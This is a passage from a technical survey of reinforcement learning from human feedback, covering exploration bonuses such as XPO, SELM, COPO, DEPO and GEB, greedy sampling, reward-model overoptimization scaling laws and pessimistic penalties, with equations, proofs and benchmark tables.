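The distribution $\mu$ represents a hypothetical dataset that covers every policy in the class as evenly as possible. The coverage coefficient for offline training instead compares a policy with the reference policy that generated the data. In the two-response case, the largest ratio to the reference policy is $1/\varepsilon$, or about 268,000 at $\beta = 0.01$, while $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2 because a dataset with equal numbers of $a$ and $b$ covers every policy. Earlier guarantees for offline training and passive exploration grow with ratios to the reference policy. XPO's bound contains no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is its main advance over online DPO.

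The coefficient may not be small for a real language model, and nobody has a practical way to calculate it for the policies that a large network can reach. For one prompt, it equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response. If the class contains a thousand policies that each always give a different response, the coefficient is at least a thousand. A large network can represent policies that favor almost any text, and the only general upper limit is the number of possible responses, about $10^{470}$ for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Xie and colleagues expect much smaller values when the policies in a class resemble one another. They also prove a version of their guarantee for policies that depend on $d$ known features, in which the number of comparisons grows with $d^2$ instead of the number of responses.

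The theorem also gives a value for $\alpha$, which depends on $C_{\text{cov}}$ and is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Exploration therefore weakens as the planned number of comparisons grows. In practice, developers have to tune $\alpha$ by hand.

### How the proof works

The proof splits a policy's shortfall into two parts. The first is $\beta$ times the difference between the log probability that the policy gives to reference responses and the log probability that $\pi^*$ gives them. By the identity above, a policy that gives them more probability than $\pi^*$ implies too low a value, and the new term in the loss penalizes this. The second part is the error in the policy's implied reward difference between one of its own responses and a reference response, which is why each comparison in the dataset is a pair of this kind.

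The DPO loss keeps this error small on pairs that XPO has already collected, but the new policy may favor responses that earlier policies rarely gave. Coverability limits how often this can happen. Once a policy favors such a response, the response enters the dataset, and later policies have to fit its labels. Summed over all rounds, the mismatch between new and earlier policies is at most about $C_{\text{cov}} \log T$. The average shortfall over the rounds therefore falls like $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}/T}$, and the best policy in the sequence does at least as well as the average.

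This argument assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees required solving optimization problems that are intractable in general. XPO's loss is differentiable, so developers can train on it with the usual gradient methods, but it isn't convex, and gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to get harder as $\beta$ approaches zero, where deliberate exploration can help most. When $\beta$ is at least about as large as the reward range, the loss becomes convex, but the policy must then stay close to the reference policy.

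Two other groups published similar bonuses in the same week. One gave no bound on the number of comparisons. The other proved a bound only for linear rewards, and that bound depends exponentially on the KL weight, which XPO avoids.

### Large reward gaps and a weak baseline

The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ weakens the bound most. The error falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the number of comparisons needed to reach a given error grows with $e^{4R_{\max}}$. This second factor is about 55 for a reward range of 1. If labelers prefer one response to another 99 percent of the time, the two rewards differ by about 4.6, and a range of that size makes the factor about 96 million.

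Xie and colleagues call this dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and note that all earlier guarantees contain it. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, disproved the conjecture that it is unavoidable. The number of comparisons their algorithm, SE-POPO, needs grows only polynomially with the reward range. In the preprint, they attribute the exponential factor to the existing algorithms rather than just to loose analysis. They also argue that the problem matters in practice, because it is common for one response to a prompt to beat another almost every time.

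XPO's guarantee rests on comparisons with the reference policy, which become less informative as the policy improves. Suppose two candidate responses have rewards of 5 and 6, while a typical reference response has a reward of 0. Labelers would prefer the candidates to the reference response 99.3 and 99.8 percent of the time, and telling these rates apart at two standard errors would take about 4,000 labels. If labelers compared the candidates directly, they would choose the better one 73 percent of the time, and about 15 labels would be enough.

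*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also criticizes how optimistic methods choose their pairs, and proves lower bounds showing that they explore inefficiently. Its algorithm directs exploration toward uncertainty in the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. The algorithm's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt{T}$ when $\beta$ is small, and the other factors in the bound are polynomial. The proof covers only a finite set of responses without prompts, so it is much further from language models than XPO's theorem.

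### The experiment

In the first version of their paper, Xie and colleagues tested XPO by training a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model for three rounds, each with a large batch of prompts. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and used an eight-billion-parameter preference model as the simulated labeler. The baseline was iterative DPO in the same setup with $\alpha = 0$. The main scores were win rates on two automated chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where the starting model scored 9.1% and 9.4%, respectively.

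| Round | $\alpha$ for XPO | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: XPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 0.000005 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

XPO trails slightly after one round and leads by about two points after three. Exploration that helps only in later rounds would produce this pattern, but so could chance. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed alone can move these win rates by 3 to 4 points, and they lacked the resources to repeat the runs. Preference training without the bonus accounts for most of the improvement over the starting model.

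Results on other benchmarks were mixed. After three rounds, XPO scored higher than iterative DPO on all five academic tests in the main table. The largest gap was in grade-school mathematics, where XPO scored 75.97 and DPO scored 72.93, although DPO had reached 77.79 in its first round. XPO scored lower on all four additional tests in the appendix, by two points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by less than one point on the others.

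"Exploratory Preference Optimization" also compares its model with one that another group trained from the same starting point. That group generated eight responses per prompt and had the preference model compare the best with the worst, a rule of thumb for getting informative pairs. XPO used a quarter as many responses and scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 (29.35 against 31.7) but higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1).

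The implementation also departs from the algorithm in the theorem, so the coverability guarantee doesn't extend to it. Xie and colleagues sampled both responses from the current policy, although they had warned that this can prevent exploration when $\beta$ is small. They applied the bonus to all responses in the dataset and clipped its log ratios at ±500 to keep training stable.

The bonus was also very weak. At the start of training, the DPO loss acts on the log probability of each response with a weight of $\beta/2$, or 0.05. The bonus, if its formula is taken as written, has a weight of 0.00001, which is 5,000 times smaller. The third round did not use the bonus, so any benefit must have come from the comparisons and policies of the first two rounds. It is therefore hard to attribute a gain of two points to optimism when the choice of seed can have a larger effect.

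For the ICLR 2025 version, Xie and colleagues removed the experiment from the main text and described the paper's focus as "purely theoretical", but left the theorem unchanged. Chen and colleagues report that SE-POPO needs fewer samples than both exploratory and non-exploratory baselines in tests that include public benchmarks, but SE-POPO is a different algorithm, designed to avoid the exponential factor in XPO's bound.

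## Other exploration bonuses and the case for doing without one

XPO encourages exploration by lowering the probability of the reference policy's responses. Three other methods also add bonuses to the DPO loss. Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM) favors moving away from the previous model, Count-based Online Preference Optimization (COPO) favors responses that are rare in the data, and data-dependent exploration (DEPO) favors pairs whose reward difference is uncertain. Theorists have since questioned whether the usual formula for such bonuses produces any optimism, and whether preference training needs a bonus at all.

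### SELM: moving away from the previous model

Among reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, favor one that also gives some response a very high reward. They measure this reward relative to the average response of the reference policy, subtract the KL penalty and substitute DPO's implicit reward. The result is a loss on the policy alone:

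$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SELM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is XPO's loss, apart from the scaling of $\alpha$. In practice, SELM replaces the reference policy with the newly trained model after every round, so the bonus moves each model away from its predecessor.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that DPO favors unseen responses indiscriminately, whereas their bonus lowers the probability of responses with low implicit rewards. Their theorem supports a weaker claim. It defines the "low-reward" distribution as proportional to $\pi\, e^{-\hat r/\beta}$, and substituting the implicit reward $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ reduces this to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every policy $\pi$. The bonus therefore lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, whether they are good or bad.

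The experiment used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, split into three parts for three rounds of training. For each prompt, the current model wrote one new response, and PairRM, a simulated labeler with 0.4 billion parameters, ranked it against the two responses already in the dataset. The best and worst of the three became the training pair. The baseline, iterative DPO, followed the same steps without the bonus. SELM used the settings that a grid search had found best for DPO.

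### COPO: rewarding rare responses

Bai and colleagues object that SELM and XPO rely on the language model's own probabilities and ignore how much the data reveal about a response. Their method, COPO, uses the pseudo-count $N$ from the coin-flipping network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right].$$

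The average is over the new policy's own responses.

Bai and colleagues used the same starting models, dataset and simulated labeler as the SELM experiment. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which correct for the automated judge's tendency to favor long answers.

| Method | Zephyr-7B, round 1 | Zephyr-7B, round 3 | Llama-3-8B, round 1 | Llama-3-8B, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
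| Iterative DPO | 20.53 | 22.19 | 30.89 | 33.17 |
| SELM | 20.52 | 24.25 | 31.09 | 34.67 |
| COPO | 26.43 | 26.91 | 33.68 | 35.54 |

A bonus can improve the collected comparisons only from the second round on, because in the first round every method draws its responses from the same starting model. SELM's scores fit this pattern, with almost no lead over DPO after one round and leads of 2.1 and 1.5 points after three. But COPO leads DPO by 5.9 and 2.8 points after the first round, and its leads shrink to 4.7 and 2.4 points by the third. Better exploration cannot explain COPO's early lead. The bonus may have improved training in some other way, or COPO's runs may have differed from the others in more than the bonus, since the DPO and SELM scores match those that Zhang, Yu and colleagues had already published.

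The bonus may also favor longer answers. COPO's Zephyr model wrote answers about 5 percent longer in the third round than in the second, while its length-controlled win rate fell from 27.21 to 26.91. Bai and colleagues suspect that writing longer answers was an easy way for the model to produce novelty.

### DEPO: rewarding uncertain pairs

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the linear confidence width to a pair of responses instead of a single one. One response, $y$, comes from the new policy, and the other, $y'$, comes from a "sampler", an earlier copy of the policy. The loss is

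$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DEPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} + b(x,y,y')\right)\right],$$

$$b(x,y,y') = c\,\sqrt{(f_y - f_{y'})^\top H^{-1} (f_y - f_{y'})}.$$

Here $f$ is a response's feature vector, $H$ is the matrix that sums the information in past comparisons, and $c$ is a multiplier. Without $b$, the expectation would be the estimated chance that the new policy's response beats the sampler's. Adding $b$ makes this estimate optimistic, especially for pairs that differ in ways labelers have rarely compared.

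Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds, using a reward model of similar size to simulate the labeler. On AlpacaEval 2, DEPO scored 41.56, compared with 36.14 for DPO, 38.23 for XPO and 40.13 for POPO, with reported error margins of 0.6 to 0.7 points. POPO is the inner loop of Chen and colleagues' SE-POPO, and its bonus is the same as DEPO's but without the width. The four methods were closer when the reward model that supplied the labels scored their responses to held-out prompts, with win rates of 72.5 percent for DPO, 72.9 for XPO, 73.2 for POPO and 74.1 for DEPO.

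The width itself may have contributed little. Sampling from the policy throughout training is slow, so the implementation computes the bonus on stored comparisons. There, the width is a fixed number inside the logistic function and can only change how strongly each stored response affects the update. The default settings limit the median width to 0.02, and a shift of that size changes the slope of the logistic function by at most 2 percent. Such a small change seems unlikely to have produced a lead of 1.4 points over POPO.

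A second experiment replaced the reward model with program tests. Of the two programs compared on each coding problem, the one that passed more tests won. On the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, DEPO solved 62.5 percent, compared with 57.6 for DPO and 58.2 for POPO. On the hard problems, DEPO solved 9.7 percent, DPO 8.7 and POPO 9.2.

### When the bonus cancels out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the usual theory of these bonuses fails to produce optimism. In that theory, training chooses the reward that minimizes

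$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) - \kappa\, \max_\pi J_\beta(\pi, r),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the reward model's loss, $J_\beta$ is regularized reward and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the bonus. Their argument has three steps:

1. The maximum over policies equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses.
2. DPO represents the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With this substitution, each term of the sum becomes $\pi(y \mid x)$, so the terms add up to 1.
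3. The bonus is therefore $\beta \log 1 = 0$ for every policy, and only the ordinary DPO loss remains.

If another divergence replaces the KL penalty, the bonus may not vanish, but it can discourage exploration. For the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two policies, the bonus becomes the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference policy's responses. This average is highest when the two policies are identical, so maximizing it pulls the model back to the reference policy. The Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ, has the same effect.

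The cancellation under the KL penalty depends on step 2. The overall level of the rewards for a prompt is arbitrary, and step 2 sets it to the one level where the bonus is always zero. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, rewards of 1 and 3 gave a value of 1.93. Subtracting 1.93 from both rewards reduces the value to 0 without changing the best policy or any preference probability. If the level is instead set so that the reference policy's responses have an average reward of zero, the same bonus equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the new one, which is SELM's term up to a constant.

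SELM achieves this by measuring rewards relative to the reference policy's responses. Li and colleagues accept that SELM, XPO and a related method called VPO are optimistic as implemented. They call a bonus optimistic if it pushes up a response's probability more strongly the less often past policies sampled that response. Their objection therefore applies more to a general formula, and to attempts to extend it beyond the KL penalty, than to the losses people have used in training.

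They also extend the result to the Pearson chi-squared divergence, but the proof for this case shows only that the bonus is flat at the reference policy, so that point could be a maximum or a minimum. It is a minimum because this bonus is proportional to the coverage coefficient minus 1. Maximizing the bonus would therefore push the policy away from the reference.

Their replacement, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), is

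$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\, g'(u) - g(u)\big],$$

where the function $g$ defines the divergence and $u$ is a positive quantity that falls as $\pi(y \mid x)$ rises, such as $1/\pi$. Under the KL penalty, the bonus reduces to $\beta$ times the average of $u$, up to a constant. Choosing $u = 1 - \log \pi$ gives the term in SELM and XPO.

Li and colleagues compared the methods under the KL penalty, using Lou and colleagues' uncertainty-aware reward model as the simulated labeler. The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts.

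| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, three versions | 79.71 to 81.00 | 74.34 to 74.98 |

None of the older bonuses beat DPO on both models, although SELM and XPO had slightly higher average rewards than DPO on both. GEB's lead is 1.2 to 2.6 points, and the comparison includes no error margins. On AlpacaEval 2, two GEB versions beat DPO and one scored lower.

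GEB made a larger difference in a test on problems with hard-to-find answers. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that the reference policy could solve within two attempts, which left about 12,000. They trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, using a program to check correctness. The models were then given 16 attempts per problem. On a 2025 competition set, the GEB models solved 28 to 29 percent of problems, compared with 23 percent for DPO. On an olympiad benchmark, they solved 65 to 66 percent, compared with 58 percent. In theory, the benefit should be largest under these conditions. However, the experiment did not include SELM or XPO, so it cannot show that GEB's particular formula was needed.

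### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, do without a bonus. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, as XPO does. It then finds the preference model that best fits all labels so far and adopts the best policy for that estimate, with no adjustment for uncertainty. Up to a constant factor, they bound the total shortfall over $T$ rounds by

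$$e^{1/\beta}\, d\, \log(N T/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate preference models, $d$ measures their complexity and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Earlier bounds for the same setting grew with $\sqrt{T}$.

This theorem doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model. It allows circular preferences and evaluates a policy by its result against its strongest opponent. Wu and colleagues also obtain logarithmic growth under the Bradley-Terry model, and in simulations greedy sampling performed about as well as methods with optimistic or pessimistic estimates. For offline training, they prove that if the data cover one good policy, the number of comparisons needs to grow only in inverse proportion to the allowed shortfall, instead of to its square.

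The proof uses two effects of the KL penalty. First, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any such reward function gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. Samples from the reference policy therefore eventually cover every policy that could be optimal. Second, the shortfall depends on the square of the estimation error. If that squared error falls like $1/t$, it adds up to about $\log T$ over $T$ rounds.

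XPO's two-response example appears to contradict this result, since online DPO without a bonus can fail there for an exponentially long time. The difference in sampling doesn't resolve the conflict, because greedy sampling takes its second response from the reference policy, which at $\beta = 0.01$ produces the better response only about four times in a million.

The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues treat $\beta$ as fixed while $T$ grows, whereas $\beta$ shrinks in the example. At $\beta = 0.01$, online DPO can lose 1/8 in each of 134,000 rounds, a total of about 17,000. The greedy bound at the same $\beta$ contains a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{43}$, so this loss is well within the bound. In general, the bound is uninformative until the number of rounds exceeds about $e^{1/\beta}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, that is 3 rounds at $\beta = 1$, 22,000 at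 $\beta = 0.1$ and $3 \times 10^{14}$ at $\beta = 0.03$, the value in DEPO's main experiment. The exponent grows in proportion to the reward range.

Greedy sampling is therefore a good choice when $\beta$ is comparable to the reward range and the trained policy must stay near the reference. For small $\beta$, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, and the two-response example shows that greedy sampling can fail.

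### Large reward gaps

The guarantees for SELM, COPO and DEPO share another weakness with XPO's, because all of them contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* traces this factor to the conversion of preference probabilities into rewards. For small errors,

$$\text{error in reward} \approx \frac{\text{error in preference probability}}{\sigma'(\text{reward gap})},$$

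where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. An error of 0.001 in the probability corresponds to a reward error of 0.004 when the two responses are equally good, 0.15 when the gap is 5 and about 3 when it is 8. Bonuses based on reward need accurate rewards, so they run into this problem whenever one response nearly always wins.

Chen and colleagues change both the bonus and the sampler that the policy is compared against. POPO's bonus is the estimated chance of beating the sampler, which never exceeds 1 however far apart the rewards are. SE-POPO runs POPO in stages and uses the policy from each stage as the sampler for the next. The sampler therefore improves with the policy, which keeps the gaps between them small enough for labels to be informative. They prove that if a response's reward is at most 1 higher than its opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most $20 R_{\max}$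 times its shortfall in preference probability, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. This factor grows linearly with $R_{\max}$ instead of exponentially.

A test by Zhang, Tang and colleagues supports the emphasis on close opponents. When DEPO drew both responses from the current policy, its average reward after three rounds was 0.21. When it drew one from the previous round's policy and the other from the original reference policy, the average was −2.63. The win rates differed much less, at 92.5 and 91.7 percent. DEPO's guarantee still contains an exponential factor, because computing its confidence width requires converting preference probabilities back into reward differences.

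### What the base model can produce

The guarantees for XPO and its relatives bound the number of labels and assume that the computation can be done. With text, however, an algorithm has to find a good answer among an astronomical number of possible ones. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study the computation required in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, for algorithms that access the base model by sampling from it. They prove that an algorithm can learn from few labels even if the base model rarely produces good responses, but its running time necessarily depends on the base model's coverage.

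If the base model gives all the good answers to a prompt a combined probability of one in a million, an algorithm needs about a million samples on average to draw one. Only a few of those samples need labels, so the number of labels can stay small while the amount of computation grows. At a probability of $10^{-30}$, finding a good answer by sampling is infeasible.

A bonus doesn't remove this limit. COPO's gradient is an average over responses that the previous model generated, so a response that never appears among them receives no bonus directly. With SELM and XPO, whether the freed probability moves to a good answer depends on what the network learned in pre-training. The mathematics experiment by Li and colleagues lies between the easy and hopeless cases. The reference policy failed to solve its problems in two attempts, but training required a correct answer to each, so the experiment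 used only problems for which a correct answer could be found.

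## Reward overoptimization and penalties on uncertain rewards

Exploration bonuses rely on new labels to correct their mistakes. When the set of comparisons is fixed, training moves the policy toward the responses that the reward model overrates most, which leads to overoptimization. Pessimistic methods lower the reward of uncertain responses to prevent this.

### Measurements with a gold reward model

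Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of responses throughout training, which would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

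They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself needs no further training. The KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$. The other method was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

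$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, chosen here for illustration, best-of-$n$ peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The score returns to its starting level at $d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. PPO has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

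Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted their later results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

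In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Huang and colleagues later proved that a KL penalty can be too weak to prevent overoptimization.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then corresponds to half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons,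 the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

New labels should reduce this problem. If developers split the same amount of optimization into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons for each round, the second formula predicts that the final gold score will be $b\,d \log k$ higher than after a single round. Four rounds would add about $1.4\,b\,d$. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they left testing it to later work.

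### The same rise and fall in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same overoptimization pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, with seven KL weights each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

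As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL penalty often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the experiment does not determine the exact shape of the curve.

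The usual training statistics did not predict overoptimization. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs had no discernible relation to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues explain this by noting that many different policies can minimize the DPO loss. Suppose a dataset contains two comparisons for one prompt, $y_1$ wins one and $y_2$ wins the other, and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. Any policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes the loss. This includes a policy that gives each a probability of 50 percent, and one that gives each the same tiny probability and almost all the rest to a third response that nobody compared.

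### How much optimization a dataset can support

Those experiments used models that are now outdated, and neither produced a clear rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for such a rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by repeating the gold-model experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons, $M$, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$.

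This peak was roughly a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. A fit to $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, and it did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when random noise changed a third of the labels. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit clearly better than $\log M$ only for the larger proxies. Under either formula, returns diminish quickly. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from 600 to about 130 billion.

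Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average improvement over the original policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\text{KL},\, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Both terms can be explained by the size of the largest of $N$ normally distributed rewards, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average when $N$ is large. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and a policy limited to a given KL divergence can select from only about $e^{\text{KL}}$ candidates. The KL divergence should therefore grow with $\log(pM)$. With ten times as many comparisons, it should increase by about 2.3, which for best-of-$n$ means drawing about ten times as many samples.

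The experiment measures a ceiling, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best $n$, and developers have no gold model. They increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset had two prompts and the largest had 1,000, so some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human labels. Their theory also assumes that the pairs to compare are chosen without information about the rewards, so the ceiling need not apply to methods that use it to select queries.

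In this theory, one can find the best policy by maximizing a proxy, the expected true reward given all the labels. Even heavy optimization of this proxy would not cause overoptimization on average, because a response that nobody compared gets the average reward. A trained network instead extrapolates from the responses it was trained on and may give an unfamiliar response a very high score. Penalties on uncertain rewards are meant to cancel such scores.

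### Lower confidence bounds

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the penalty its clearest theoretical justification. They assume that the reward is a linear function $\theta^\top f$ of known features and apply the linear confidence width to whole policies. Let $\bar f_\pi$ be the average feature vector of a policy's responses, $v$ a fixed reference vector and $H$ the matrix that sums the information in the comparisons. The pessimistic estimate of the policy's reward is

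$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top(\bar f_\pi - v) - c\,u(\pi), \qquad u(\pi) = \sqrt{(\bar f_\pi - v)^\top H^{-1} (\bar f_\pi - v)}.$$

This lower confidence bound is the policy's lowest average reward under any plausible $\theta$. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest bound. The reference vector $v$ matters because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward between responses. If some feature has the same value in every response, the data contain no information about its weight, and without $v$ the penalty could be very large for all policies. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

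In the earlier example with 99 comparisons of length, the width was 0.1 for one unit of length and 1.0 for one citation. Suppose the estimated reward is 0.5 for the extra length and 0.8 for the citation, and $c = 1$. Relative to a typical response, the lower confidence bound is 0.4 for the longer answer and −0.2 for the answer with a citation. A pessimistic policy that can make only one of these changes writes the longer answer. If the estimates are right, it gets 0.3 less reward than it would have gotten by adding the citation.

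The guarantee follows from a short argument. The multiplier $c$ is large enough that, with high probability, the estimate of every policy's reward is wrong by at most $c\,u(\pi)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, $\hat\pi$ the one that the algorithm returns and $J$ the true reward relative to $v$. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - 2c\,u(\pi^*).$$

The first inequality holds because the pessimistic estimate is no higher than the truth, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest pessimistic estimate. The third holds because the unpenalized estimate for $\pi^*$ is at most $c\,u(\pi^*)$ too low, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. Without the penalty, the shortfall could be as large as $c\,u(\pi^*) + c\,u(\hat\pi)$. The term $u(\hat\pi)$ can be large because maximizing an estimate favors overestimated policies, which often have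 large widths. Pessimism removes this term, so a small bound requires good coverage only of the best policy.

Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four responses in which the policy that maximizes the ordinary estimate falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. In a simpler case, labelers compare a poor response only once, with a good one whose reward is 1 higher, and all their remaining labels are for other responses. That label has a 27 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the maximum-likelihood estimate puts the poor response as far ahead of the good one as the allowed range of rewards permits, and no number of labels on other responses corrects this.

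The same inequality holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so this is a case of single-policy concentrability. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the algorithm may not find it. No method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor across all problems with equally good coverage. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a full neural network, and they suggest approximations, including penalties that keep the policy close to the original model.

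### Worst-case and variance-penalized ensembles

With an ensemble of $K$ reward models, researchers can apply pessimism to neural networks by penalizing each response separately. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the average score with two pessimistic rules:

$$r_{\text{worst}}(x,y) = \min_k r_k(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{var}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

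The worst-case rule has no setting to tune, but its penalty grows with the size of the ensemble. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below it. The table shows the rules applied to responses A (1.0 ± 0.1) and B (0.8 ± 0.6) from the first example.

| Rule | A | B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
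| Variance penalty, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
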